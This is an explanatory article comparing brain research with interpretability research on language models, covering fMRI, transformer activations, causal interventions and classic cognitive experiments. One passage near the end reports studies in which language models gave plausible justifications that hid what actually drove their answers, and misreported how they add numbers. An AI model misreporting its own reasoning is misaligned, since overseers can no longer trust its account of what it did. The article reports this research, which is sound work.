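# Studying thought in brains and in language models: brain imaging, cognitive experiments and direct access to activations

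## What do scientists record when they study a brain or a language model?

Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that takes in, stores and transforms information. Its evidence about people comes from their behaviour in experiments and, with the help of neuroscience, from measurements of their brains. Researchers now also apply its methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is an artificial neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, which piece of text is likely to come next. No programmer wrote the rules it uses, which formed during training as billions of numbers. The people who build these models therefore have a problem familiar to psychologists, because nobody can tell from the outside how the system performs its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour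 by its internal representations and computations.

Neuroscientists measure physical signals from active brain cells, but they always miss most of the cells. Interpretability researchers copy the numbers a language model computes from the computer's memory, and they can record all of them.

### Neurons, brain areas and blood oxygen

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. According to BrainFacts' *Brain Primer*, they vary widely in shape but share a plan: a cell body, branching dendrites that collect signals from other neurons, and an axon that carries the cell's own signal away and passes it to the next cell across a junction called a synapse. Incoming signals add up where the cell body meets the axon. If the sum is high enough, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called an action potential, or spike. The usual figure for the number of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion, but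 *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) compared the studies behind it and found the true number uncertain, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion.

A brain area is a much larger unit, a patch of tissue that anatomists distinguish from its neighbours because structure, connections or function change at the border. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* (2024) compares two modern maps of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. One of them divides the cortex into 180 areas in each hemisphere. Its makers averaged data from 210 healthy young adults and drew borders where they found sharp changes in thickness, connections, functional specialisation or myelin, the fatty insulation around axons. Earlier researchers had described only 83 of the 180 areas. A report that some area was active therefore depends on a particular map and on an average anatomy that no single person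 has.

Many such reports come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, and does not record spikes. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (2026) treats this signal as the combined response of blood vessels to the energy that neurons need. An fMRI image consists of voxels, small blocks of tissue with one value each. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give 27 cubic millimetres as a typical voxel size, a cube three millimetres on a side, and its value reflects the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrodes inside the brain can record the spikes of single cells, but they reach only nearby cells, and researchers can place them only in the few people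 whose medical care or clinical trial involves opening the skull.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all modern large language models use a design called the transformer. The unfinished sentence "The capital of France is" can show how it works.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may be split at points that don't match any linguistic division. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identification numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The sentence about France becomes five tokens, one for each word.

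Next, the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. The small example model in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and uses 768 numbers for each. Gemma-3-4B, an openly available Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu analyzed in *MicroLens* (2026), uses 2,560. At this stage, the list for "France" contains little information beyond the token's identity.

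The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma-3-4B and 96 in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the process in a way that most of the field has since taken over. Each token position has a residual stream, a running list of numbers. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back:

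new list = old list + output of attention + output of the feed-forward part

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head, one of several that work side by side in a layer, reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" may start out with both sporting and animal properties, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the position of "is" can draw on "France", but not the reverse. The model makes its prediction at the last position, so attention has to move information about France there.

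After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list at "is" by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to one. The program draws a token from this distribution, most likely "Paris", and adds it to the end of the sentence. It then repeats the process with six tokens, and can write a whole essay this way.

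The numbers that the network computes as it processes text are its activations. With five positions, 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per position in each layer, the residual stream alone has 435,200 activations. If "Japan" replaces "France", the activations at the last two positions change, while those at "The", "capital" and "of" do not. The network also has weights, about four billion in Gemma-3-4B, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the token that came next in a vast collection of text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights are fixed after training, so they are the same for both sentences.

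In *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) call a network's weights "loosely analogous" to the strengths of synapses. But they note that a network, unlike a biological brain, usually learns in a separate first phase and then processes new input with fixed connections.

The same looseness applies to the units from which engineers build a network. An artificial unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function *f*:

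output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The summing resembles what happens at the base of an axon because early designers had neurons in mind. Storrs and Kriegeskorte suggest interpreting the output as the firing rate of an idealised neuron that responds instantly, never adapts to a steady input and needs no pause after a spike. They place such networks midway between detailed simulations of spiking cells, which other researchers build, and abstract models of cognition. A language model does not simulate neurons. Its attention heads succeeded largely because of an engineering advantage, which is that they let a computer process whole documents at once during training.

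### Behaviour, recording and intervention

Despite these differences, researchers ask similar questions about both systems and can use the same three kinds of evidence: what the system does, what happens inside it at the time, and what changes when someone interferes. For example, they might ask whether "Paris" is represented inside the system before the system produces the word. "Before" means a fraction of a second earlier in a person and in an earlier layer in a model.

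Behaviour gives indirect evidence. People who mean to say "crushing blow" sometimes say "blushing crow". The start of "blow" has moved into the first word, so speakers must have prepared part of the second word before they finished saying the first. Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, cite such slips, and the finding that people take longer to start saying longer words, as reasons to think that speakers prepare whole words. The output of language models gives similar evidence. To write "an" rather than "a", a model seems to need some information about the noun that follows. *What's the plan?* (2026) examines this case. But the output alone can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the model chose "an" for statistical reasons and then had to choose a noun that fit it.

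In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) lowered fine electrode arrays into the left prefrontal cortex of five patients who were awake during brain surgery, and recorded 272 neurons while the patients produced more than 4,000 words. In the half second before a word, the firing of 127 of these neurons (46.7%) carried information about its sounds. A statistical decoder using the whole population could predict the upcoming sounds with a score of 0.75, where guessing gives about 0.5. Krasa and colleagues studied two people with paralysis who tried to say nonsense words such as "kahnahsh", and could decode all three consonants before the signal to speak. These results make it likely that when someone names the capital of France, the sounds of "Paris" are present in the brain before the mouth moves. Neither study tested the earlier step,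 in which the person recalls which city it is.

In a model, researchers can examine that earlier step. The simplest method applies the readout that normally follows the last layer to an intermediate layer. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining such techniques to non-experts, compares this to asking what the model would choose if it had to commit at that layer. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this method to the sentence used above. "Paris" ranks first around layers 20 to 25, then gives way to a separate token, "Paris" with a space in front, which is the form the sentence needs. The fact seems to appear before the correct form of the word. Two other readout methods showed no such peak in the same model, so the finding depends on the method as well as the model.

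A deeper limit of recording is that information can be present in a brain or a network without affecting what it does, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) stress in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. For example, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had language models from three families complete rhyming couplets and trained simple decoders on the activations at the end of the first line. The decoders could identify the coming rhyme in all three families, and more easily in larger models. Ma and Rui then copied activations from one run into another to see whether the rhyme would change. The information at the line break had a real effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept drawing on the rhyme word itself, further back in the text.

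That second step is an intervention, which can show whether something causes a result or only occurs alongside it. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a few example pairs of countries and capitals, followed by a new country, such as France. At the position of "France", they removed the part of the residual stream that pointed in the direction for "France" and added twice that amount in the direction for "Japan". At the best layer, the model then gave the second country's capital in 73% of 100 such pairs. A change of the same size in a random direction never worked, while pasting in the complete list of numbers from a prompt about the second country worked in 99%. When the prompt named Russia, pasting in Japan's numbers produced "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but from layer 22 the answer stayed "Moscow". By then, later positions already carried the answer, a dozen layers before the model's output.

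Nobody can intervene in a person's brain this way. Neurologists learn what they can from the speech problems that follow strokes, but they can't choose which tissue a stroke destroys. In animals, neuroscientists can do much more with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically chosen neurons. Ku and colleagues cite experiments that implanted false memories with this method. For the question about "Paris", the human evidence consists of behaviour and recordings, with no causal evidence.

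Interventions need interpretation too. *What's the plan?* reports signs of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in both rhyming and question answering, whereas Ma and Rui found that only one of the models they tested actually relied on a planned rhyme. *What's the plan?* used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, while Ma and Rui copied over activations that the model itself had produced. Perhaps steering shows what a model can respond to and copying shows what it ordinarily uses, but the two studies do not settle this.

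### Three levels of explanation

All this evidence is meant to reveal a mechanism, a term with a fairly definite meaning in cognitive science. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why. A cash register adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the items makes no difference. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as adding digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which may be wheels or transistors. Ku and colleagues apply the same scheme to language models, and it extends easily to the example of the capital of France.

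| Level | Question | A person who says "Paris" | A model that writes "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Giving a listener the right answer | Predicting the next token |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps lead to the solution? | Possibly: recall the city, find its name, prepare the sounds | Possibly: carry information about France to the last position, arrive at "Paris", fix its form |
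| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Neurons, synapses, brain areas | Units, weights, attention heads |

A mechanism is a procedure together with the parts that carry it out, so it spans the two lower rows. Behaviour is mostly evidence about the upper two, since errors and delays can favour one procedure over another without showing where it runs. Recordings and interventions start from the parts. A language model's physical parts are the transistors of a computer chip, which engineers understand very well, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, but which don't explain what the model says about France. Interpretability researchers therefore choose to treat the network's units and weights, one level above the hardware, as the parts in the bottom row.

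Marr's levels are only loosely related. Different procedures can produce the same sum, and any one of them can run on a mechanical calculator or a silicon chip. A person and a language model that both answer "Paris" might use the same procedure even though they have no physical parts in common, or they might share nothing except the answer.

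## Why are some neuroscientists and cognitive scientists turning to language models?

Some brain scientists are drawn to language models partly because experiments on a model could teach psychologists something about people, if the two sometimes use the same procedure. In *Why do neuroscientists perform experiments with language models?*, Hamada (2025) explains the move by its timing, changes in the research system and careers.

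*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog post by the neuroscientist Hamada, describes how neuroscience turned into "big science" in the 2010s, with large projects and shared data platforms. The International Brain Laboratory, for example, recruited laboratories around the world, had them put many mice through long, repetitive tasks, and collected the results in public databases. Scientists who already analyse data from other laboratories can easily move on to studying a network that someone else has trained, and an open language model requires neither animals nor a scanner. Hamada argues that such networks became both an object of study and a shared platform in the 2020s. Some researchers use them to study representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same things in similar ways. Hamada uses language models to quantify psychological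 constructs, which are qualities, such as anxiety, that psychologists can't observe directly.

Hamada also describes a career turning point for young neuroscientists, and has made this kind of career change. The Japanese researcher directory researchmap lists Hamada's 2019 doctorate from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology and current post as a research team leader at the company Araya.

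### A system that talks and that researchers can take apart

Neuroscientists have never had a good laboratory animal for studying language. They can map a cat's visual cortex in detail, but a cat has no language areas. The singing mice of Central America take turns in their exchanges, but turn-taking is only a small part of conversation. Both examples come from *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. People have language, but researchers may put electrodes into their brains only in rare medical cases, so scientists who study single neurons turn to rats, as Trott notes in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*.

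The language networks of the 1980s simulated single skills, such as forming the past tense of verbs. Large language models were the first systems other than people that could hold a conversation, and researchers can also look inside them, damage them and undo the damage. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who studies vision at Columbia University, told The Transmitter that large language models, unlike the models neuroscientists had long built, "perform cognitive tasks and feats of intelligence".

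Some of the enthusiasm for language models comes from disappointment with neuroscience. At a workshop at New York University in March 2023, Grace Lindsay, who works there on psychology and data science, said that her field "is not delivering" because after more than a century it has no general theory of the brain. She proposed merging it with AI research and other disciplines that study such systems into a single science called "neural systems understanding". In 2019 Lindsay, Kriegeskorte, the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others had already argued that scientists should explain brain function by a network's architecture and the way it learns, and worry less about fine biological detail. Supporters of this view point out that artificial networks produce humanlike output from very crude imitations of neurons, so the detail may not matter much. But the output alone can't settle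 this, because different mechanisms can produce the same output.

An experiment on vision illustrates what such networks offer. Brain scans had shown for decades that some areas of the visual cortex respond more to faces than to other objects, but not why. People might be born with these areas, or might develop them by seeing many faces early in life. Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at Justus Liebig University Giessen, and her team trained one network to recognise 450 kinds of object and to name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. Disabling some units harmed the recognition of faces or of objects but not both, while disabling an early layer harmed both equally. The network had therefore developed separate face units in its later layers, although nobody had built them in.

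Dobs and her colleagues concluded that the brain also acquires its face areas through experience. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that experience can be enough, since a brain might still be partly specialised for faces at birth. Their control experiment produced a more persuasive result. They trained a network to categorise food and expected no specialised units, because no food area was known in the visual cortex. The units appeared anyway, and other teams later found areas specialised for food in the human brain. Researchers could not have tested the same idea in people, because they would have had to raise them without seeing faces or food.

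### Testing claims about learning and grammar

Language models might also help resolve a dispute in linguistics. Many followers of Noam Chomsky hold that children hear too little language, and too few of the sentences that would reveal its rules, to work out grammar from examples alone. They conclude that some knowledge of grammar must be innate. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A language model starts with no rules of grammar, so training one can show how much grammar a learner could get from examples.

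One objection to comparing language models with people is that models are typically trained on far more text than any child hears. Eghbal Hosseini, then a doctoral student of the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that models become proficient after about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of ten. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is still unequal because children speak in full sentences long before they are ten and learn from people and objects around them as well as from words.

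Two other students of Fedorenko used a model to ask whether grammatical form or word meaning matters more when people understand a sentence. They measured how well the model's activations matched recordings of brain activity in people who had read or heard ordinary sentences, then gave the model altered versions of those sentences. Leaving out "the" or swapping neighbouring words had little effect on the match. Changing the nouns and verbs made a large difference, as when "The quick brown fox jumped" becomes "The quick brown jump foxed", which keeps the order of word classes but makes no sense. Fedorenko takes this as evidence against the Chomskyan view that syntax is the core of language. However, the people never saw the altered sentences, so the experiment directly shows only what the model is sensitive to.

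Large conferences now include such work. The *Invited Speakers* at CogInterp's 2025 workshop included the linguist Christopher Potts, who spoke on using interventions inside networks to reassess poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. Another was James McClelland, who helped build one of the past-tense networks of the 1980s and spoke on whether language models have thoughts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Investigating Human-Like Processing in Large Language Models* presents findings by early-career researchers, the group Hamada had in mind.

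Linguists disagree about what a model stands for in these experiments. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models can serve linguists as model systems. In *Are language models models?*, one of many commentaries published with the article, Resnik assesses this claim at Marr's three levels. He finds it plainly untrue at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the level of algorithms, and doubtful at the level of the problem to be solved. He accepts language models as tools but thinks that calling them cognitive models feeds hype. In the grammar experiments, a linguist can use a model as a tool to show that examples are enough to learn some rule, without assuming that children learn it the same way. To explain how children learn it, the linguist needs the stronger claim that the model is a cognitive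 model.

### Grants, salaries and jobs

Scientists also have financial reasons to move to AI companies. Jones (2025) reports in *Now hiring* that these companies have stepped up their search for neuroscientists, partly because brains run on about 20 watts and the companies want to save energy, and partly because neuroscience has well-tested methods for finding out why a complex system behaves as it does. Ray Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, says scientists are being both pushed out of universities and drawn in by companies. The push includes cuts to public funding in the United States. In June 2025 The Transmitter estimated that the National Institutes of Health had cut $323 million in neuroscience grants. In The Transmitter's *How will the field's relationship to industry change over the next decade?*, the vast majority of neuroscientists surveyed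 expected closer ties with industry, and many expected falling public funding to be a cause.

The pull is easier to measure, though only for AI researchers in general. A study summarised in Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) linked publication records to US Census data on employers and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single AI researcher, though few neuroscientists can expect anything like that.

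No published figures show how many neuroscientists or cognitive scientists joined AI companies in 2025 or 2026, or how many took up language models while staying at a university. The evidence consists of individual cases, and not all of them involve research on language models. Aldo Battista left New York University, where he studied how the brain chooses between options such as what to have for dinner, and joined Meta in September 2025. He works on the networks that recommend posts to social media users, not on explaining language models. He told Jones that he wanted to have an impact on people, and that he likes the quick feedback: "You can measure if people are liking the algorithm more".

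Critics who suspect that companies set the agenda can point to remarks like this one. They can also cite the Census study, which found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI if professors and students leave for the companies that build it. But money can't explain the whole movement. Lindsay made her case two years before the 2025 grant cuts, and she, Kriegeskorte and Fedorenko all held university posts. Grant cuts may still push scientists who stay at universities towards models, because experimenting on a small open model costs much less than keeping a colony of monkeys.

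### An appeal to neuroscientists and its reception

The best-known invitation to study neural networks like organisms came from Chris Olah, an AI researcher who led interpretability work at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, he said that if an alien organism with these networks' abilities had landed on Earth, biologists would be fighting for the right to study it. Olah had long argued for examining networks neuron by neuron. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could understand a network's insides, and he credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to do so.

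Some of Olah's examples already resembled findings in neuroscience. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, his team had found a unit that responded to pictures of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of his written name. Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in human patients that responded similarly to the actress Halle Berry. Olah also found that networks with different designs and training data often developed the same circuits, which are sets of connected units that together carry out a computation, and he wondered whether some of these circuits form in people too. He conceded that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

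Lindsay's team found units in an image-recognition network that fired only for certain objects. When they traced the flow of information, they found that these units contributed nothing to the network's overall ability to recognise things. The same could be true of the artificial units that respond to Spider-Man, or of the neurons in human brains that respond to Halle Berry.

In March 2026 Olah made his case to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience in Lisbon with 1,366 participants. He asked the organisers not to put the talk online. The fullest account is the blog post that also describes the mouse databases. Its author wrote it about a month later, using notes from the auditorium. There seems to be no other eyewitness account, so the details depend on one person's memory and judgement.

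According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, Olah began his talk with his fears, including AI systems that don't do what their makers intended, new weapons, authoritarian governments using AI, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He told the audience they had "two to three years" to make a difference. He argued that language models do more than parrot text, because a system can't keep improving at prediction without at some point acquiring a kind of understanding, which he thought these models had done. Several times he asked the neuroscientists to help explain them. His reasoning, as the attendee reconstructs it, was that brains and language models both consist of neurons, and that language models are much easier to study, so a field that can't explain them probably can't explain brains either.

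The attendee accepted both points, and the second is a warning that is hard to dismiss. If scientists can't understand a model when they can see every weight and run unlimited experiments, they have little reason to expect success with a brain, which they can record only in part. Still, models might be difficult for reasons that don't apply to brains, and methods that work on models might fail on brains. The two share at least one difficulty. Harvard researchers write in the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* that biological neurons typically encode several concepts at once, and interpretability researchers have the same trouble with artificial units.

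By this account, the talk did not win over the audience. They applauded a hostile question, and mocking pictures appeared in the conference chat, though one person said at dinner that the pictures were in poor taste. Perhaps the urgency put people off more than the argument did. Olah ended by saying that he felt a kinship with Enrico Fermi, the physicist who fled Europe with his family before the Second World War. The attendee found the talk of a short deadline exasperating and took the ending as a call to join Anthropic or similar organisations.

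The attendee's main objection was that Olah had misjudged what neuroscientists want. Ten years ago, people fascinated by intelligence in general and people fascinated by brains could work in the same department without noticing the difference. Since then, most of those interested in intelligence in general have moved to AI research, which has far more money, while those interested in brains have stayed. The attendee stayed, and would still rather understand the intelligence of a worm than that of a superhuman machine. Facts about language models can't refute this preference, because someone who wants to know how a worm finds food has to study worms, however easy it is to look inside a language model.

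Neuroscientists were arguing about AI well before this keynote. In Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), recorded at Cosyne's twentieth anniversary, two of the conference's founders, Tony Zador and Alex Pouget, still disagreed about what neuroscience and AI owe each other. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports a related disagreement in November 2026 over whether large models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work. Others see the models as an opportunity that requires care. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) describes a "gold rush" and wants to adapt the models before relying on them.

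Conference programmes suggest that interest in language models is much stronger in some parts of the field than in others. COSYNE (2026) listed 20 workshops, on subjects such as synapses, social behaviour and the replay of memories. One dealt with mechanistic interpretability in brains and machines, and none had language models in its title. The *Keynote Lectures* (2026) at CCN, a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, included one by Brenden Lake on using AI to address classic debates in cognitive science and another by Alona Fyshe on whether a "(stochastic) parrot" can understand people.

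## How much can behaviour alone reveal about thinking?

Psychologists inferred mental steps from behaviour long before anyone could scan a brain. In the nineteenth century the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders gave people two versions of a task, one of which needed an extra mental operation, and took the difference in reaction time as the duration of that operation. This method works only if the extra operation leaves the others unchanged and the experimenter already knows which operations each version involves.

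### Timing a search of memory

A psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories avoided adding or removing operations, and instead changed how often people had to perform the same one. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students between one and six digits, one after another. Two seconds later came a warning signal and a test digit, and the students pulled one lever if it was among the digits they had memorised and another if it was not. They chose the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so their errors revealed almost nothing. Their reaction times followed a very regular pattern:

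mean reaction time = 397 ms + 38 ms × number of digits in memory

This line accounts for 99.4% of the variation in the average times. Sternberg concluded that people search serially, comparing the test digit with one remembered digit at a time, and that each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. The other 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand. The students said they had silently repeated the digits, but the search ran about four times as fast as silent speech can, so it must have been a different process.

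Sternberg also compared the slopes for "yes" and "no" answers. Someone who stops searching at a match will check, on average, (*s* + 1)/2 of *s* digits before answering "yes", but all *s* before answering "no", so the line for "yes" should rise half as steeply. The two lines were nearly parallel, which suggested to Sternberg that people search to the end of the list even after finding the digit. This requires more comparisons, but it could save time if stopping to check for a match is slow.

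The alternative is a parallel search, which compares all the digits at once. If the comparisons run independently and vary in duration, the person has to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of six tends to take longer than the slowest of two. Reaction time would therefore rise with the number of digits, but less and less steeply, and Sternberg calculated that the observed rise was too large for such a search. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, pointed out that this argument excludes only parallel searches with unlimited capacity, in which each comparison runs equally fast regardless of how many others are running. If the comparisons share a limited capacity, each extra digit slows all the comparisons.

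A simple model shows how closely such a search can imitate a serial one. Suppose that the durations vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and that all the comparisons together proceed at a fixed rate *v*. While *k* of them are unfinished, each proceeds at the rate *v*/*k*, so the next one finishes after 1/*v* on average, whatever *k* is. The others then share the capacity it leaves free. A search through *s* digits takes *s*/*v* on average, exactly as if the person had compared them one by one. With 38 milliseconds for 1/*v*, the average time spent on comparisons is as follows:

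| Digits in memory | One at a time | All at once, unlimited capacity | All at once, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 57 ms | 76 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 79 ms | 152 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 93 ms | 228 ms |

More trials of the same kind can't distinguish the serial model from the shared-capacity model, because the two make identical predictions, but a different experiment might. Townsend recommends slowing down two operations separately and then together. If the operations happen one after the other, slowing both should cause a delay equal to the sum of the separate delays. If they happen at the same time and the person has to wait for both, the delay should be smaller than that sum, because the slowed operations overlap. The test assumes that each change affects only one operation.

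The dispute has lasted for decades. Emory University's teaching page *Scanning Short-Term Memory* cites a 2016 review in which Sternberg weighed the evidence and still judged serial, exhaustive search the best explanation. Townsend objected to researchers who saw a straight line and assumed the search was serial, treating a convenient description as fact.

### Patients with opposite impairments

Brain damage gives psychologists another kind of behavioural evidence. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison (H.M.) to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could repeat a short string of digits, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who had the opposite problem after a head injury. K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, but learned and retained lists of words normally.

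Either patient alone would prove little. Forming lasting memories might be harder than repeating digits, so losing some general mental resource would affect it first. But K.F. found repeating digits harder, and the loss of a single resource can't explain both patients. Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. This pair also counted against a popular theory of the time, that information had to pass through a short-term store to reach long-term memory. If that were true, K.F. should have had trouble learning anything by ear.

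A double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a separate system for each task, though psychologists often conclude that it does. David Plaut showed why in 1995 with an artificial network. Some patients have more trouble reading abstract words such as "truth", while others have more trouble with concrete words such as "table". Plaut's network, which he had built with Shallice, used the same connections to read both kinds of word by way of their meaning. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning mostly affected abstract words. Severe damage to the connections that then corrected errors in the meaning mostly affected concrete words, which relied more on that correction. The network produced a double dissociation without a separate system for either kind of word. Plaut also found that random damage of the same size in the same place sometimes had opposite effects, so a researcher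 who picks out striking single cases might find a double dissociation by chance.

A double dissociation shows that two tasks don't depend on exactly the same things to the same degree. Katharina Dobs's team impaired face or object recognition separately by disabling units in their vision network, and could then examine those units. Neurologists have to work with whatever damage an injury has caused, in a brain that may have reorganised itself since.

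### What people say about their own thinking

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that asking people how they think can be unreliable, because they often don't know what caused their choices. They had asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

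In another experiment, participants memorised word pairs that included "ocean" and "moon". This made them about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they named it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases guess at a plausible cause of their behaviour, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual cause. In support, they found that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants.

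Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the problem lay in the questions. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 36 by 24 in their head might say "four times six is twenty-four, carry the two". They are only voicing what they are already attending to, and researchers can check the report against their errors and pauses. Asking them why they chose a method requires them to theorise about themselves, which may also change how they do the task. The shoppers had nothing to report about the position of the stockings because they had never attended to it.

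Later evidence supports this distinction. In a 2011 analysis, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons of people who thought aloud with people who worked in silence, and found that thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance. Instructions to explain one's thinking did change performance, usually for the better. Thinking aloud therefore probably leaves the thought process intact, but the resulting report can still be incomplete. Nobody who takes Sternberg's test can report a comparison that lasts 38 milliseconds, so thinking aloud would not have revealed whether the search is serial.

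### Psychological tests for language models

Researchers can use all these methods on language models, though reaction time needs a substitute. A model that answers without writing out its reasoning passes each token through the same number of layers, so an easy question takes about as long as a hard one. For models that write out their reasoning first, the number of tokens they write is a closer equivalent. In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported that such models write more on the kinds of problems that take people longer. This is evidence that the same kinds of problems are hard for both, but different procedures could produce the same pattern, as with the straight line in Sternberg's data.

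Another weakness of standard psychological tests is that they may appear in a model's training data. When Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a series of classic problems in 2022, it wrongly judged, like most people, that "Linda", a former student activist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Textbooks have repeated this problem for forty years, so the model could have learned the typical answer along with the question. Researchers usually address this by writing new problems with the same logic, or by altering the old ones so that the memorised answer becomes wrong.

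In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In the original problem, a woman finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and an OpenAI model of the time still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. Such controls are more necessary now that models are far more capable, because a correct answer to a familiar problem could come from either reasoning or memory.

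A model's answers also depend on how a question is worded and formatted. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that formatting changes, such as different spacing or separators, could shift the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. People are sensitive to wording as well, and judge a treatment differently if a doctor describes survivors instead of deaths, but an extra colon would hardly affect their answers. Researchers can therefore learn little about a model from a single version of a question, and careful studies average over many versions.

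The wording of a question can also hide an ability. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on several theory-of-mind tests. It did as well as people or better on most of them, but poorly at recognising social blunders, such as a guest insulting curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the guest knew. It did well when the team asked instead whether the guest was more likely to have known or not, so it could draw the right inference but had avoided committing to it.

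In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested language models' verbal reports with an experiment similar to the stocking experiment. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic several worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern. Researchers who traced a model's activations found that it can also misreport how it adds two numbers.

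### Models that suspect a test

People who take part in experiments often try to guess the purpose. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne called the cues they rely on "demand characteristics". He also showed how willing participants are to comply. Looking for a task that anyone would refuse, he gave people 2,000 sheets of addition problems and told them to keep working. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. Participants who guess the hypothesis may try to confirm it, and those who expect to be judged may behave better than usual.

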